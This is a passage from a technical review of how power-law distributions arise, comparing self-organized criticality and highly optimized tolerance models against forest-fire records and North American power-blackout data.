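Processes with neither cascades nor barriers can also produce α = 0.5. One example is the time an unbiased random walk takes to return to its starting point. The numbers of species in biological genera, whose distribution the statistician Udny Yule explained in the 1920s, have an α of about 0.5. In the simple version of his model that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, the number of species in a genus grows exponentially at rate s, and the ages of genera follow an exponential distribution with rate g. Large genera are rare because old genera are rare, and α = g/s.

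The same arithmetic would apply to fires that grow by 10% a minute while firefighters have a 5% chance of putting each one out in any minute. Their sizes would follow a power law with α of about 0.5, without a critical point or firebreaks.

*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists HOT and sandpiles among the mechanisms that produce power laws, along with random walks and several kinds of growth. It suggests that power laws may be so common because "many roads lead to them". *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022) also includes processes in which the set of possible outcomes shrinks at each step. The table gives some of the simplest mechanisms.

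| Mechanism | How it works | α |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that stops at random times | Sizes grow exponentially at rate s and stop growing at rate g | g/s |
| Random growth above a floor | Sizes rise or fall by a fixed factor, fall more often than they rise, and cannot drop below a minimum | 1 if sizes double or halve, and halving is twice as likely |
| Preferential attachment | Each new member starts a new group with probability q, or joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size | 1/(1 − q) |
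| Mixture of exponentials | Losses at each site are exponential, but the average loss varies greatly between sites | Depends on how common sites with large average losses are |
| Heavy-tailed inputs | Each failure removes one unit, and the sizes of the units already follow a power law | The same as for the units |

Heavy-tailed inputs can be hard to exclude as an explanation, as the example of blackouts shows. If each blackout cut off one whole town, and every town were equally likely to lose power, the number of customers affected would follow the distribution of town populations. Clauset and colleagues estimate α = 1.37 ± 0.08 for US towns and cities, well within the uncertainty of their estimate for blackouts. Real blackouts don't follow town boundaries, but we can't exclude even this crude explanation from the exponent alone.

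Mixtures are another serious rival explanation, because most loss records combine many systems. Ferres and Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, studied 2.1 billion movements by mobile-phone users in Chile. They compared the longest trips of 1,537 people with samples of the same size drawn from the whole population. Their test rejected a power law for 53% of the individuals but only 17% of the pooled samples. They conclude that the power law is a property of the pooled data, not of individual movement.

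Manning and colleagues had to combine many model forests to fill in the power law where barriers are sparse. A pooled record with α = 1/d may therefore fit their HOT theory well, even though no single forest in it has enough large stands to show that power law.

Some researchers test for criticality by checking whether several exponents are consistent with each other. In critical branching, for example, the sizes of cascades have α = 0.5, their durations have α = 1, and size grows as the square of duration. But *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) points out that such a relation holds with or without criticality. If size reliably grows as the square of duration, any power law in size implies a power law in duration with twice the exponent. Marković and Gros recommend comparing whole scaling functions, the curves that distributions from systems of different sizes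 share after rescaling. These often differ more between classes of critical systems than exponents do, but a record from one system of fixed size isn't enough to determine them.

A claim about mechanism needs statistical support for the distribution and separate evidence that the proposed mechanism operates in the system. Clauset and colleagues similarly end their paper by calling for methods to validate the models behind power laws as well as the power laws themselves.

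### Observations that separate the mechanisms

The order in which losses occur contains information that their distribution leaves out. After a large avalanche in a sandpile, the risk of another should depend on how much load has built up since. A system that sweeps through its critical point should have large collapses at fairly regular intervals. The PLR model assumes independent disturbances, so one loss should help little in predicting the next unless the designer changes the layout. This evidence is easy to misread because droughts and storms cluster losses under any mechanism, and even in an optimized forest a burnt stand can't burn again until it regrows. A direct record of the load is more useful than the dates of the losses alone.

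Observing how small rearrangements affect losses is a stronger test. A stray tree matters a great deal in the firebreak of a designed forest but hardly at all in a large random forest at the critical density. Investigators can open one barrier at a time in a detailed simulation, or look for real failures that spread through a faulty barrier. But any working barrier would matter in this way, even if nobody had optimized its position, so sensitivity to rearrangement is evidence of protective structure and only indirect evidence of optimization.

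Researchers can test whether the structure is adapted to disturbances by observing what happens when the disturbances strike in different places. If new power lines start fires in parts of a forest where fires rarely started before, HOT predicts a sharp rise in large fires, whereas a forest of randomly placed trees at the critical density should show no change.

Ferres and Gonçalves used the Covid-19 lockdowns as a comparable natural experiment, and their results show how a change in an exponent can be misread. The fitted exponent α rose from 0.66 to 0.74 during lockdown, as they had expected if the power law came from mixing trips of different scales. But when they used only trips made before the lockdown and gave more weight to people who travelled less widely, α rose from 0.67 to 0.81. A change in the mix of travellers could explain the whole shift, so they had to follow the same individuals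 through the lockdown to learn more. Likewise, anyone studying a shift in ignitions should compare the same forests before and after, since a pooled exponent may change simply because different forests are burning.

A forest's layout can provide evidence without any loss data. In the two-dimensional continuum version of HOT, places where sparks are 1,000 times as common should have stands a hundredth of the size, with ten times as much firebreak per hectare. Maps of ignitions and firebreaks could test this prediction, since the gaps in a random forest have no relation to the sparks. But roads could produce a similar pattern by accident, because they divide the forest and bring in people who start fires. A poor match wouldn't rule out optimization either, since the separate owners in the model of Vorobeychik and colleagues spread their firebreaks almost evenly.

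The two explanations differ most clearly on density, because an optimized layout can keep a system safe well above the critical point. The critical density of a real system is usually unknown, but an investigator with a good simulation can test for an optimized layout by rearranging the parts at random while keeping the density fixed. This raises the average loss more than 25-fold in the designed forest, but would leave it about the same in a randomly planted forest at the critical density.

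## Forest fires: two models against the records

Forest fires allow the most direct comparison of SOC and HOT. Each theory has its own forest fire model, fire agencies have kept records for decades, and supporters of both theories have fitted the same four data sets.

### The Drossel–Schwabl model

In 1990 Bak, Tang and Kan Chen proposed a model in which trees grow at random and fire passes from each burning tree to its neighbours. *Phase Transitions in a Forest-Fire Model* recounts that simulations soon showed it was not critical. Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl added lightning in 1992, and their version became the standard SOC model of fire. Each cell of a grid is either empty or holds a tree, and three rules apply:

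1. At each step, a tree grows in an empty cell with a small probability p.
2. Lightning strikes a tree with a much smaller probability f.
3. The whole cluster connected to that tree burns at once and leaves empty cells.

The ratio θ = p/f is the number of chances trees have to grow between lightning strikes. At θ = 1,000, trees fill about 40% of the grid, so about 600 of the 1,000 chances fall on empty cells and produce a new tree. In a steady state, trees burn as fast as they grow, so each strike burns about 600 trees on average. Only 40% of strikes hit a tree and start a fire, so the average fire burns about 1,500 trees.

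The claim that the model is critical applies to the limit where p and f/p both approach zero. When p is very small, almost no trees grow during a fire, and when f/p is very small, many grow between fires. In this limit the average fire size grows without bound, so a power law can extend over any range of sizes. Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1994) reported in *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model* that the exponents stayed the same when they changed the symmetry of the lattice or let trees be immune to fire. Early simulations in two dimensions gave a density exponent of about 1.15, or α = 0.15. This tail is so heavy that about half of the fires that reach a given size also reach 100 times that size.

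### Whether the model is critical

An overgrown patch in the model forest does not burn until lightning starts a fire, whereas an overloaded cell in a sandpile topples immediately. The patch can therefore grow far beyond the critical density before it burns. Grassberger (2002), in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, describes the result as a mosaic of patches, most of them far above or far below the critical density. The variation in fire size comes largely from the variation in patch size.

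Grassberger simulated grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 cells, with θ as high as 256,000. At a true critical point, raising θ should extend the power law to larger fires without changing its shape. The exponent for medium-sized fires settled at α = 0.19, but a bump among the largest fires kept growing as θ increased. A line drawn across the tops of the bumps gave α = 0.11, and a single power law cannot have both exponents. Grassberger attributes the bump to fires that spread from one patch into the next.

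Earlier simulations had suggested that the density of trees would level off at about 0.408, but Grassberger measured 0.411 at the largest θ, and it was still rising. He conjectured that it eventually reaches 0.5927, the critical density for random planting, though only at a θ of around 10^40. *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, which Gunnar Pruessner and Henrik Jensen published in the same year, also found signs that the model never becomes scale-free. In 2009, *Self-organization without conservation* treated the question as settled and described the model's steady state as not critical, despite its apparent power laws.

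Palmieri and Jensen (2020), in *The Forest Fire Model*, showed that results from the model can easily mislead. For values of θ between 250 and 1,000, the distributions of tree density have the same shape after rescaling, which physicists usually take as good evidence of scaling. At larger θ the shapes no longer match. Palmieri and Jensen estimate that the density would reach 0.5927 at a θ of about 10^37, and they see no particular reason why it should stop rising there. Reaching that θ in their set-up would take a grid of about 10^40 cells, whereas the whole surface of the Earth has room for only about 5 × 10^14 trees at one per square metre.

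Palmieri and Jensen find that the model spends most of its time in a broad range of densities around 0.4, where clusters fluctuate strongly. Rather than dismiss the model, they compare this behavior with measurements of rainfall and brain activity. Real systems may never show more than an approximate power law over a limited range.

More recent mathematical work also finds limits to the power law. Białecki, Bagchi and Tutiya (2025), in *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, approximately solved a related model on a branching network without loops. The distribution of cluster sizes follows a power law at small sizes and falls off almost exponentially at larger ones. Van den Berg and Nolin (2022), in *A 2D forest fire process beyond the critical time*, studied a forest in which a cluster burns as soon as it reaches a certain size. They attribute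 their result to "fire lanes" that emerge in the forest, cover a negligible share of the land and are robust enough to regrowth. They expect the same in the Drossel–Schwabl model. If they are right, random fires can create firebreaks that nobody designed, so barriers in a real landscape are weak evidence for HOT.

No forest comes near the limit, so the model's true critical behaviour matters little when comparing it with fire records. But its approximate power law must still match their slope.

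### Fire records as evidence for SOC

Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, found that four sets of fire records followed power laws over many orders of magnitude in area. They noted that a simple SOC model of forest fires behaves similarly.

| Records | Years | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fish and Wildlife Service lands | 1986–1995 | 4,284 |
| Largest fires in the western United States, from tree rings | 1150–1960 | 120 |
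| Alaskan boreal forests | 1990–1991 | 164 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1926–1991 | 298 |

*Some Properties of Sandpile Models as Prototype of Self-Organized Critical Systems* (2020) gives density exponents of 1.3 to 1.5 for US and Australian fires, depending on the area, which means α is between 0.3 and 0.5. The Drossel–Schwabl model has an α of 0.15 to 0.19. The exponents from the records imply that 3% to 13% of the fires that reach 0.1 square kilometres go on to reach 100 square kilometres, compared with 27% to 35% under the model's exponents.

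Many researchers nevertheless treated the straight line as the important finding. Turcotte, Malamud and colleagues (2002), in *Self-organization, the cascade model, and natural hazards*, again offered the forest-fire model as an analogue of real fires. Ricotta (2001) reported that power laws were generally seen as the most striking signature of SOC, and interpreted exponents that varied between landscapes as consistent with it. But varying exponents are awkward for SOC, because the theory is appealing for its insensitivity to detail.

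*Characterizing wildfire regimes in the United States* (2007), by Malamud, James Millington and George Perry, analysed 88,916 fires on US Forest Service land between 1970 and 2000, dividing the country into ecological regions. Scientific American reported that the ratio of small fires to large ones fell from east to west. The researchers suggested that differences in population and forest fragmentation might be responsible.

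Malamud and colleagues also concluded in 1998 that researchers can use the record of small and medium fires to quantify the risk of large ones, as they do for earthquakes. This requires the same power law to hold across the whole range of fire sizes. In *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, Reed and McKelvey (2002) examined six regions of North America and judged that a simple power law could not describe the full range in those regions.

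### The HOT model and the Los Padres record

Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, refitted Malamud's four data sets with the PLR model. Carlson and Doyle were part of the team. The model sets α = 1/d, or 0.5 for fires that spread over a surface, so apart from the total number of fires only two quantities remain to adjust:

number of fires of size l or more ∝ (C + l)^(−0.5) − (C + L)^(−0.5).

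C is a cutoff at small sizes. L is the largest possible fire, and the second term brings the curve down to zero at that size. The formula fit all four data sets closely. The curves nearly coincided when Moritz and colleagues shifted them to allow for different sizes and numbers of fires.

The team also used a fuller record from Los Padres National Forest, which covers 8,700 square kilometres of coastal California, most of it shrubland. About 800 fires burned 9,900 square kilometres there between 1911 and 1995, and the largest 15 accounted for half of that. Moritz and colleagues set C at 0.1 square kilometres and L at 1,000. The table shows the median and mean fire sizes that their formula gives with these cutoffs, counting fires of at least 0.1 square kilometres, and how those sizes change when another theory's exponent replaces 0.5.

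| | α | Median fire (km²) | Mean fire (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drossel–Schwabl model | 0.19 | 2.9 | 58 |
| PLR model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Continuum HOT model | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Los Padres record | | 0.8 | 12 |

The PLR exponent fits the record best of the three. With the Drossel–Schwabl exponent, 800 fires would have burned about 46,000 square kilometres, more than four times the real total. The continuum model of Newman and colleagues, which is also a HOT model, underestimates the total by an even larger factor. The record therefore supports one derivation of the HOT exponent over another, but the theory alone did not determine in advance which one applied to forests.

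For the very largest fires, however, Clauset and colleagues estimated α = 1.2 ± 0.3, using fires on US federal land above about 26 square kilometres. This is compatible with 1.5 and looks hard to reconcile with 0.5. Part of the difference from 0.5 comes from the upper cutoff. In the PLR formula, the local slope steepens as fires approach the maximum size L, doubling to 1 at a quarter of L. Fitting only the largest fires therefore gives a larger exponent than fitting the whole record.

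This steepening doesn't support the explanation that Manning and colleagues gave for the two HOT exponents. In their cuts model, small losses follow the steeper slope and large losses the shallower one, so the curve flattens as size increases, whereas the curve for fire records steepens. The conflict is not decisive, because the cuts model is one-dimensional and has no upper cutoff of this kind, but it does mean that the match to the large fires depends heavily on L.

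Moritz and colleagues rejected Malamud's method of extrapolation for a related reason. Different factors drive small and large fires, and a line fitted to small fires ignores the cutoff. They warn that extrapolating this way can cause relatively large errors in the estimated probability of large fires.

### A fire simulator without a designer

A good fit to the PLR model does little to explain why a landscape without a forester should resemble an optimized one. Moritz and colleagues therefore used HFire, a computer model that takes terrain, vegetation and weather and calculates how fast fire spreads. They applied it to the Santa Monica Mountains, which cover about 900 square kilometres near Los Angeles and have shrubland similar to that of Los Padres.

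HFire divides the land into cells 100 metres across. After a fire, the vegetation in each cell regrows through the stages typical of its plant community. The simulations used hourly weather drawn at random from several hundred ordinary days in local records, plus four-day spells of Santa Ana winds, when humidity often falls below 5% and winds reach 80 kilometres an hour. Fires started in random places and died out in any cell where they would have spread more slowly than a set threshold. This rule represented both firefighting and natural extinction.

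Moritz and colleagues set their realistic baseline at eight ignitions and four Santa Ana spells a year, with a threshold of about 120 metres an hour. A 500-year simulation with these values reproduced the Los Padres distribution almost exactly, except for the two largest fires. That exception makes sense because the largest Los Padres fire covered about as much land as the entire simulated region.

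When the team moved the weather, spread threshold or ignition rate outside the realistic range, the results departed from the power law that HOT predicts. Replacing young shrubs with a non-native annual grass caused the most striking departure. The grass burned easily, frequent fires kept the shrubs from recovering, and each fire left more grass behind. Eventually most fires crossed the whole landscape, and the distribution had a smaller α and an excess of very large fires.

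Moritz and colleagues see the match as a sign that HFire has captured aspects of HOT, even though the model doesn't optimize anything. They hypothesize that plants and fire have shaped each other for so long that a realistic map of today's vegetation already contains the organization HOT describes. As a starting point, which they admit is simplistic, they suggest that ecosystems tend towards the greatest total growth their fires allow.

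Ignitions in the simulation were equally likely everywhere, which counts against this interpretation. Uniform sparks produce no heavy tail on Carlson and Doyle's lattice, so the heavy tail in HFire must have another source. A defender of HOT could reply that the classes of disturbance are types of weather rather than places, and that natural barriers stop fires on ordinary days but fail in rare, extreme winds. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a landscape nobody had optimized would also burn more in high winds. The grass simulations have the same limitation, since adding flammable fuel would make fires larger in almost any landscape.

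Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that no known process of selection acts on whole ecosystems. They add that some plants may benefit from becoming more flammable, so selection on individual species would not obviously minimize the area burned. Randomly rearranging the vegetation in HFire would test HOT more directly, since the simulated fires should become much larger if HOT is right.

### An exponent of one half without optimization

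Carlson later helped to show that an exponent of 0.5 does not require HOT. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* (Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson, 2012) models a fire as a changing number of burning parcels of land. Each parcel ignites new ones at one rate and burns out at another. When the rates are equal, the size of the fire is distributed like the return time of a random walk, and α is exactly 0.5, the same as for critical branching.

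Petrovic and colleagues argue that equal rates are natural for a compact fire, because the burning parcels form its edge and each one lights about one more as the edge moves outward. This explains why the ratio of the rates should be close to 1. But if each parcel is one acre, a power law that extends to 1,000 square kilometres, or about 250,000 parcels, is possible only if the ratio stays within a few tenths of a percent of 1. Weather changes it by far more than that. If the ratio were spread evenly between 0 and 1, α would be 1, as it is for a sandpile that sweeps through its critical point.

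The match with 0.5 is also sensitive to firefighting. In *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024), α near the critical point is (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the rate at which firefighters put out parcels divided by the rate at which a single parcel burns out by itself. A γ of 0.4 raises α from 0.5 to 0.7. An earlier paper on the same model, *Birth-death-suppression Markov process and wildfires* (2023), treats 0.5 as the observed value to reproduce. Fire records include both fires that crews fought and fires they left alone, so a single exponent for all of them would need some explanation in this model too.

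Vegetation density and fire shape separate the theories better than fire sizes do. Petrovic and colleagues object that SOC, taken literally, predicts sparser vegetation than real burnable land has, and ragged, fractal fires where real ones are compact. The density objection is strong, since the Drossel–Schwabl forest is even sparser than a random forest at the critical density. The shape objection is less clear-cut. Grassberger found that medium-sized fires in the model are almost compact, while the largest are more ragged than clusters at the percolation threshold. HOT forests are dense and have compact fires, so they resemble real landscapes more closely in both respects. But a fire that spreads steadily outward through continuous fuel will also be compact, even if nothing has optimized the land.

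### Weather and terrain

SOC and HOT both attribute the heavy tail to the arrangement of the forest, but some ecologists think it may come from the weather. Boer, Grierson and Gill raised this possibility in *Power-law Behaviour of Wildland Fires Reflects Fractality of Fire Weather?* (2005). Boer, Sadler and colleagues later reported, in *Spatial scale invariance of southern Australian forest fires mirrors the scaling behaviour*, that fires in southern Australia scale in the same way as the weather that drives them.

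A fire that spreads at a steady speed in all directions burns an area proportional to the square of its duration. If the durations of dry, windy spells follow a power law with α = 1, and each fire lasts as long as its spell, burned areas would have α = 0.5. This would happen even without a critical density or well-placed barriers in the forest.

The dataset *PyroStack* (2026) follows 6,994 US wildfires and prescribed burns at 12-hour intervals. The largest 10% of fires account for 72% of the burned area but only 41% of the observations. The average large fire therefore has about six times as many observations as the average smaller one, and burns nearly four times as much land in each. Both duration and speed contribute to the tail of the size distribution. Weather strongly affects both, but fuel and terrain affect them too, so the figures show only that the weather explanation is plausible.

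Weather may also affect fires by changing how well the forest's fuel is connected. McKenzie and Kennedy (2011), in *Scaling Laws and Complexity in Fire Regimes*, point out that falling humidity can carry fuels past a percolation threshold. Vegetation that is damp enough to stop a fire in the morning may be dry enough to carry it in the afternoon. The same forest can then be below the critical point on one day and above it on another, with no slow process holding it at that point.

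Terrain also creates barriers to fire. *Evidence for scale-dependent topographic controls on wildfire spread* (Povak, 2018) finds that the influence of topography depends on the scale of the fire, and suggests that the recent increase in wildfire may reflect a breakdown of the links between landscape and fire that used to regulate it. *Topographic Disorder, Wind Coupling, and Directional Fire Spread* (2026) adds terrain and wind to a lattice model. At the model's threshold, a fire that escapes the obstacles around its starting point within about the first hundred steps is unlikely ever to go out. The paper also shows that estimates of exponents can depend heavily on how closely the tested parameter values are spaced. Estimates of one exponent ranged from 1.3 to 42 on a coarse grid of values and agreed only on a much finer grid.

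Past fires also act as barriers. In *Wilderness shapes contemporary fire size distributions across landscapes of the western United States*, Haire, McGarigal and Miller (2013) cite earlier evidence that fires in wilderness areas, where managers often let them burn, can limit later fires by using up fuel. This resembles the patches in the Drossel–Schwabl forest-fire model more than planned protection. Boer, Johnston and Sadler (2011) found that simple rules can create or destroy that model's scale invariance, so it is risky to infer from a power law in nature that the same process is at work in a real forest.

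Ecologists have also questioned whether fire sizes follow a power law. *Global fire size distribution*, a 2016 comparison of eight areas around the world, found that a lognormal distribution was a suitable fit. A lognormal is still heavy-tailed, so most of the practical problem remains. But the lognormal fit removes the main evidence for SOC and weakens the case for a mechanism that predicts α = 0.5 everywhere.

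### Whether the tail is changing

If weather and fuel moisture help determine the tail of the fire-size distribution, a warmer and drier climate should change it. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) finds that the sizes of US wildfires are becoming more heavy-tailed. It models the sizes of ordinary fires with a neural network and those of the largest fires with a generalized Pareto distribution, a family that includes power-law tails. Dryness had the largest effect on both ordinary and very large fires. Wind speed and calendar year mattered relatively little, which suggests that drier conditions account for much of the trend.

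Neither theory's standard exponent allows for this, because α is supposed to be universal in the Drossel–Schwabl model and depends only on the number of dimensions in the PLR model. HOT does predict more large fires when disturbances change faster than the barriers can adapt, and the grass simulations show α falling when the fuel changes. But the model of Petrovic and colleagues also produces more very large fires once fire spreads faster than it burns out, so a heavier tail is not evidence for HOT in particular.

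Australia's 2019–2020 fire season is harder for SOC to explain. In *The emergence of scale-free fires in Australia*, Nicoletti, Saravia and colleagues examined fires from 2000 to 2020 and found that scale-free fires emerged in that season. The distribution of fire sizes then kept its shape when they coarsened the map. Their forest-fire model reproduces this at the edge of a percolation transition. A forest that organized itself to a critical point should be close to it in ordinary years too. The results fit better with an exceptional season that pushed the landscape to the threshold from outside.

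Evidence from elsewhere is less specific. *Climatic and Hydrological Changes Drive Contemporary Fire Regime Transitions* (2026) reports that mean fire size in the Pantanal, a South American wetland, has grown by 3.86 hectares a year since 1985, with a change point in 2018. A rising mean could reflect a heavier tail, but it could also result from fewer small fires.

Some of the largest fires do not fit either theory's basic model, in which one spark starts one cascade. *Multi-ignition fire complexes drive extreme fire years and impacts* (2026) studies fires that start separately and merge, including very large ones in California in 2020 and Canada in 2023. Lightning storms can start many fires at once, and persistent dry weather can sustain them. A barrier between two stands does little if both are already burning. Counting a merged complex as one fire can also make the tail of the recorded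 size distribution heavier, even if the separate fires are no larger than before.

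## Power blackouts

Engineers choose every line, generator and protective device in a power grid, so the optimization that HOT requires can come from design. Nobody designed the landscapes in the fire records, so applying HOT to them requires some other source of optimization. Grids also have a plausible source of SOC, since rising demand for electricity keeps pushing lines towards their limits.

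### How a blackout spreads

A transmission grid carries high-voltage power from generators to local networks along many alternative paths. If the current on a line exceeds a safe limit, a protective relay trips the line, opening switches that disconnect it. This protects the line from damage, but the power it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload and trip.

Suppose three identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 60 MW and one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each and the grid keeps working. If each carries 80 MW and one trips, the load on the other two rises to 120 MW each, and both trip. The same initial fault takes out all three lines if each was carrying more than two thirds of its limit.

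In September 2011, a technician near Yuma, Arizona, opened a hand-operated switch too early and shorted out a major line. Power moved to other routes and overloaded more lines, leading to one of North America's largest blackouts (Fairley, 2016, *Averting the Blackout of the Century*).

Unlike forest fires, failures in a power grid can jump to distant parts of the network, because the loss of one line changes the flows everywhere, as Dobson, Carreras and colleagues point out in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). Relays can also have hidden faults that appear only when a nearby line trips. Heavy loading makes these problems worse because a tripped line shifts more power onto other lines, those lines have less spare capacity, and operators have fewer options.

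Dobson and colleagues show the effect of loading in a simple model called CASCADE. Many identical components start with random loads, and each failure adds the same small load to every other component. Suppose there are 1,000 components that fail at a load of 100, and each failure adds 0.05. If the initial loads are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures. If they are spread evenly between 50 and 100, twice as many components are just below the limit, so the average rises to 1. This average is the R₀ of the branching model, so raising the mean load from 50 to 75 brings the system to its critical point.

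### The North American record

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published a record of large blackouts. Utilities had to report, among other incidents, uncontrolled losses of at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes and outages that left more than 50,000 customers without power for at least an hour. The record therefore leaves out the smaller and more common failures of local distribution networks.

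In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, an average of one every 12.8 days. They measured size by power lost, customers affected and energy not delivered. All three measures had power-law tails, with α between about 0.3 and 1. Weather triggered about half the blackouts, but leaving these out hardly changed the distributions. This supports the idea that the size of a blackout depends more on the state of the grid than on the trigger.

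Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the record to 2006 and separated the western and eastern grids. They also corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts, because utilities file their NERC reports quickly and later investigations are more reliable. They estimated α with the method of Clauset and colleagues, who had found 1.3 ± 0.3 for the number of customers affected in a shorter version of the record.

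| | Western grid | Eastern grid | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts with data on power lost | 185 | 307 | 512 |
| α for power lost | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 1.16 ± 0.10 |
| Goodness of fit, p | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| α for customers affected | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Goodness of fit, p | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

A power law is plausible in every case except power lost in the east, an exception that Carreras and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large blackouts. The estimate of 1.16 for the whole continent is higher than the estimate for either of its two main grids, probably because the continental fit covers only blackouts above 850 MW, while the regional fits start at about 250 MW. The slope therefore seems to steepen for larger blackouts, as it does for fires.

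These exponents make average blackout sizes unreliable for planning. The western grid has about five blackouts a year of more than 100 MW, with an estimated mean size of 1,500 MW. Carreras and colleagues calculate that a single year's average falls within 500 MW of that mean only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time.

They also estimate how much blackouts of different sizes contribute to the total cost. They assume that cost grows as the power lost raised to the exponent 1.5, because larger blackouts tend to last longer. With α close to 1, blackouts in each tenfold size range then cost about three times as much in total as those in the range below. In the western record, blackouts above 1,000 MW cost roughly 12 times as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is instead proportional to the power lost, the larger blackouts still cost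 between 2 and 3 times as much.

### Correlations in time

If a grid organizes itself, past blackouts should influence later ones through the repairs and upgrades that follow them. Carreras and colleagues tested this with the Hurst exponent H, which measures how much the range of the running total of losses around its trend widens over longer periods. Without long-term correlation, H is 0.5, and a period ten times longer gives a range about 3.2 times wider. If bad periods tend to persist, H is higher, and at 0.6 the range becomes 4 times wider.

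The evidence for correlation has weakened as the record has grown. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Initial Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in Electric Power System Blackouts*, found an H near 0.7 in five years of data. Fifteen years of data gave about 0.6, and the 22-year record gives 0.57 for power lost and 0.52 for customers. Both measures are still about 0.6 in the east, but in the west they are 0.46 and 0.53, which is close to no correlation. The independent disturbances assumed by the PLR model would explain the western figures equally well.

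Researchers also disagreed about the intervals between blackouts. Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, found that long intervals were more common than an exponential distribution predicts and that the number of blackouts varied with the season. They concluded that SOC was a doubtful model for blackouts. In 2016, Carreras and colleagues replied that random triggers would produce the same intervals if the rate of triggers changed slowly over the years. In their fit, the rate for the whole continent ranges from one blackout every 34 days to one every 6 days.

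They added that the intervals depend on the triggers, whereas SOC concerns how the grid responds. This defence is fair because a sandpile can have avalanches of all sizes whether grains arrive regularly or at random. But it also means that exponential intervals can't be evidence for SOC. In 2004, Carreras and colleagues had used such intervals to argue that the correlations between blackouts came from the grid and not from its triggers.

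The same paper compared the record with a computer sandpile, adjusting the supply of grains so that avalanches were as frequent as blackouts. After rescaling, the size distributions matched closely, and so did the correlations in time. Carreras and colleagues did not claim that a sandpile models a grid. The match shows only that SOC could produce such a record, so they also needed a model with lines, generators and engineers.

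### The OPA model

That model is OPA, named after the institutions where its developers worked: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. It simulates many decades of a grid's operation, with at most one blackout a day, at peak demand. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) describes its rules.

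On the fast scale, which represents minutes to hours, a cascade runs as follows:

1. Each line fails with a small probability, which represents accidents and bad weather.
2. The model calculates the flows and sets the generators to meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits of the lines. Cutting customers off counts as very expensive, so the model avoids it wherever possible.
3. Each line that reaches its limit in this calculation trips with a fixed probability.
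4. If any line has tripped, the model repeats steps 2 and 3 until no more lines trip. The demand it could not meet is the size of the blackout.

On the slow scale, the grid changes from day to day:

1. Demand grows by 0.005% a day, or 1.8% a year, with random daily variation around this trend.
2. Every line that overloaded during a blackout gets extra capacity, usually between 1% and 10%.
3. When spare generating capacity falls below a set margin, the model adds more at randomly chosen sites whose lines can carry the power.

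Growing demand brings power lines closer to their capacity, while upgrades raise that capacity. When lines are lightly loaded, few overload, so few are upgraded and demand catches up with capacity. When they are heavily loaded, blackouts are frequent and many lines are upgraded. The grid settles where capacity grows as fast as demand.

In this steady state, if the flow on a line grows by 1.8% a year and each upgrade adds 10% to its capacity, the line must overload during a blackout about once every five years. If each upgrade adds only 1%, the line must overload almost twice a year. Blackouts trigger investment in OPA, so the grid cannot keep up with demand without them. When Carreras and colleagues made the upgrades smaller than about 1%, the grid collapsed into constant blackouts.

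The balance keeps the grid near a critical point because the risk of a cascade rises very steeply around a certain loading. Dobson, Carreras and Newman, in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, report such a critical loading in both abstract models and simulations of power systems. Well below it, there are too few overloads to keep capacity growing. The grid can't stay well above it either, because there are too many overloads. Carreras and colleagues find two critical points, one where lines reach their limits and customers lose power without any line tripping, and another where many lines trip. Which kind of blackout dominates depends partly on how much spare generating capacity the grid has.

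### Comparing OPA with real grids

OPA reproduces the power-law tails in recorded blackout sizes, and its Hurst exponent of about 0.55 is close to that of the North American data. It also helps explain why reliability has improved so little. In the model, strengthening lines does not reduce blackouts for long, because demand grows to use the extra capacity. An analysis from the 1970s found one blackout every 14 days in the United States, nearly the same rate as in 1984–1998. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. But the rate within the NERC record seems to have varied several-fold, so its apparent stability is only weak evidence for this feedback between capacity and demand.

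Hines and colleagues also found that blackouts were more frequent at peak hours, in late summer and in midwinter. High demand at those times would make cascades more likely, as OPA assumes. But any grid with limited capacity would show the same pattern, whether or not it had self-organized.

Matching the exponent is a harder test for OPA. Dobson and colleagues report that OPA gives an α of about 0.6 for power lost on an idealized network of 382 nodes, while the western record gives 0.98 ± 0.10. At 0.6, about 6% of the blackouts that reach a given size also reach 100 times that size, compared with about 1% at 0.98. OPA's α is closer to the values Dobson and colleagues list for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, which range from 0.6 to 0.9.

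In 2013, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Degala tested OPA more realistically on a 1,553-node model of the western grid. They set its parameters from utility data where they could, and reported that the simulated blackouts broadly matched the historical ones. This makes OPA a credible tool for studying the western grid. It is weaker evidence that the real grid reached its present state the way OPA does, because a model can reproduce the sizes of blackouts without reproducing the decades of decisions that led to them.

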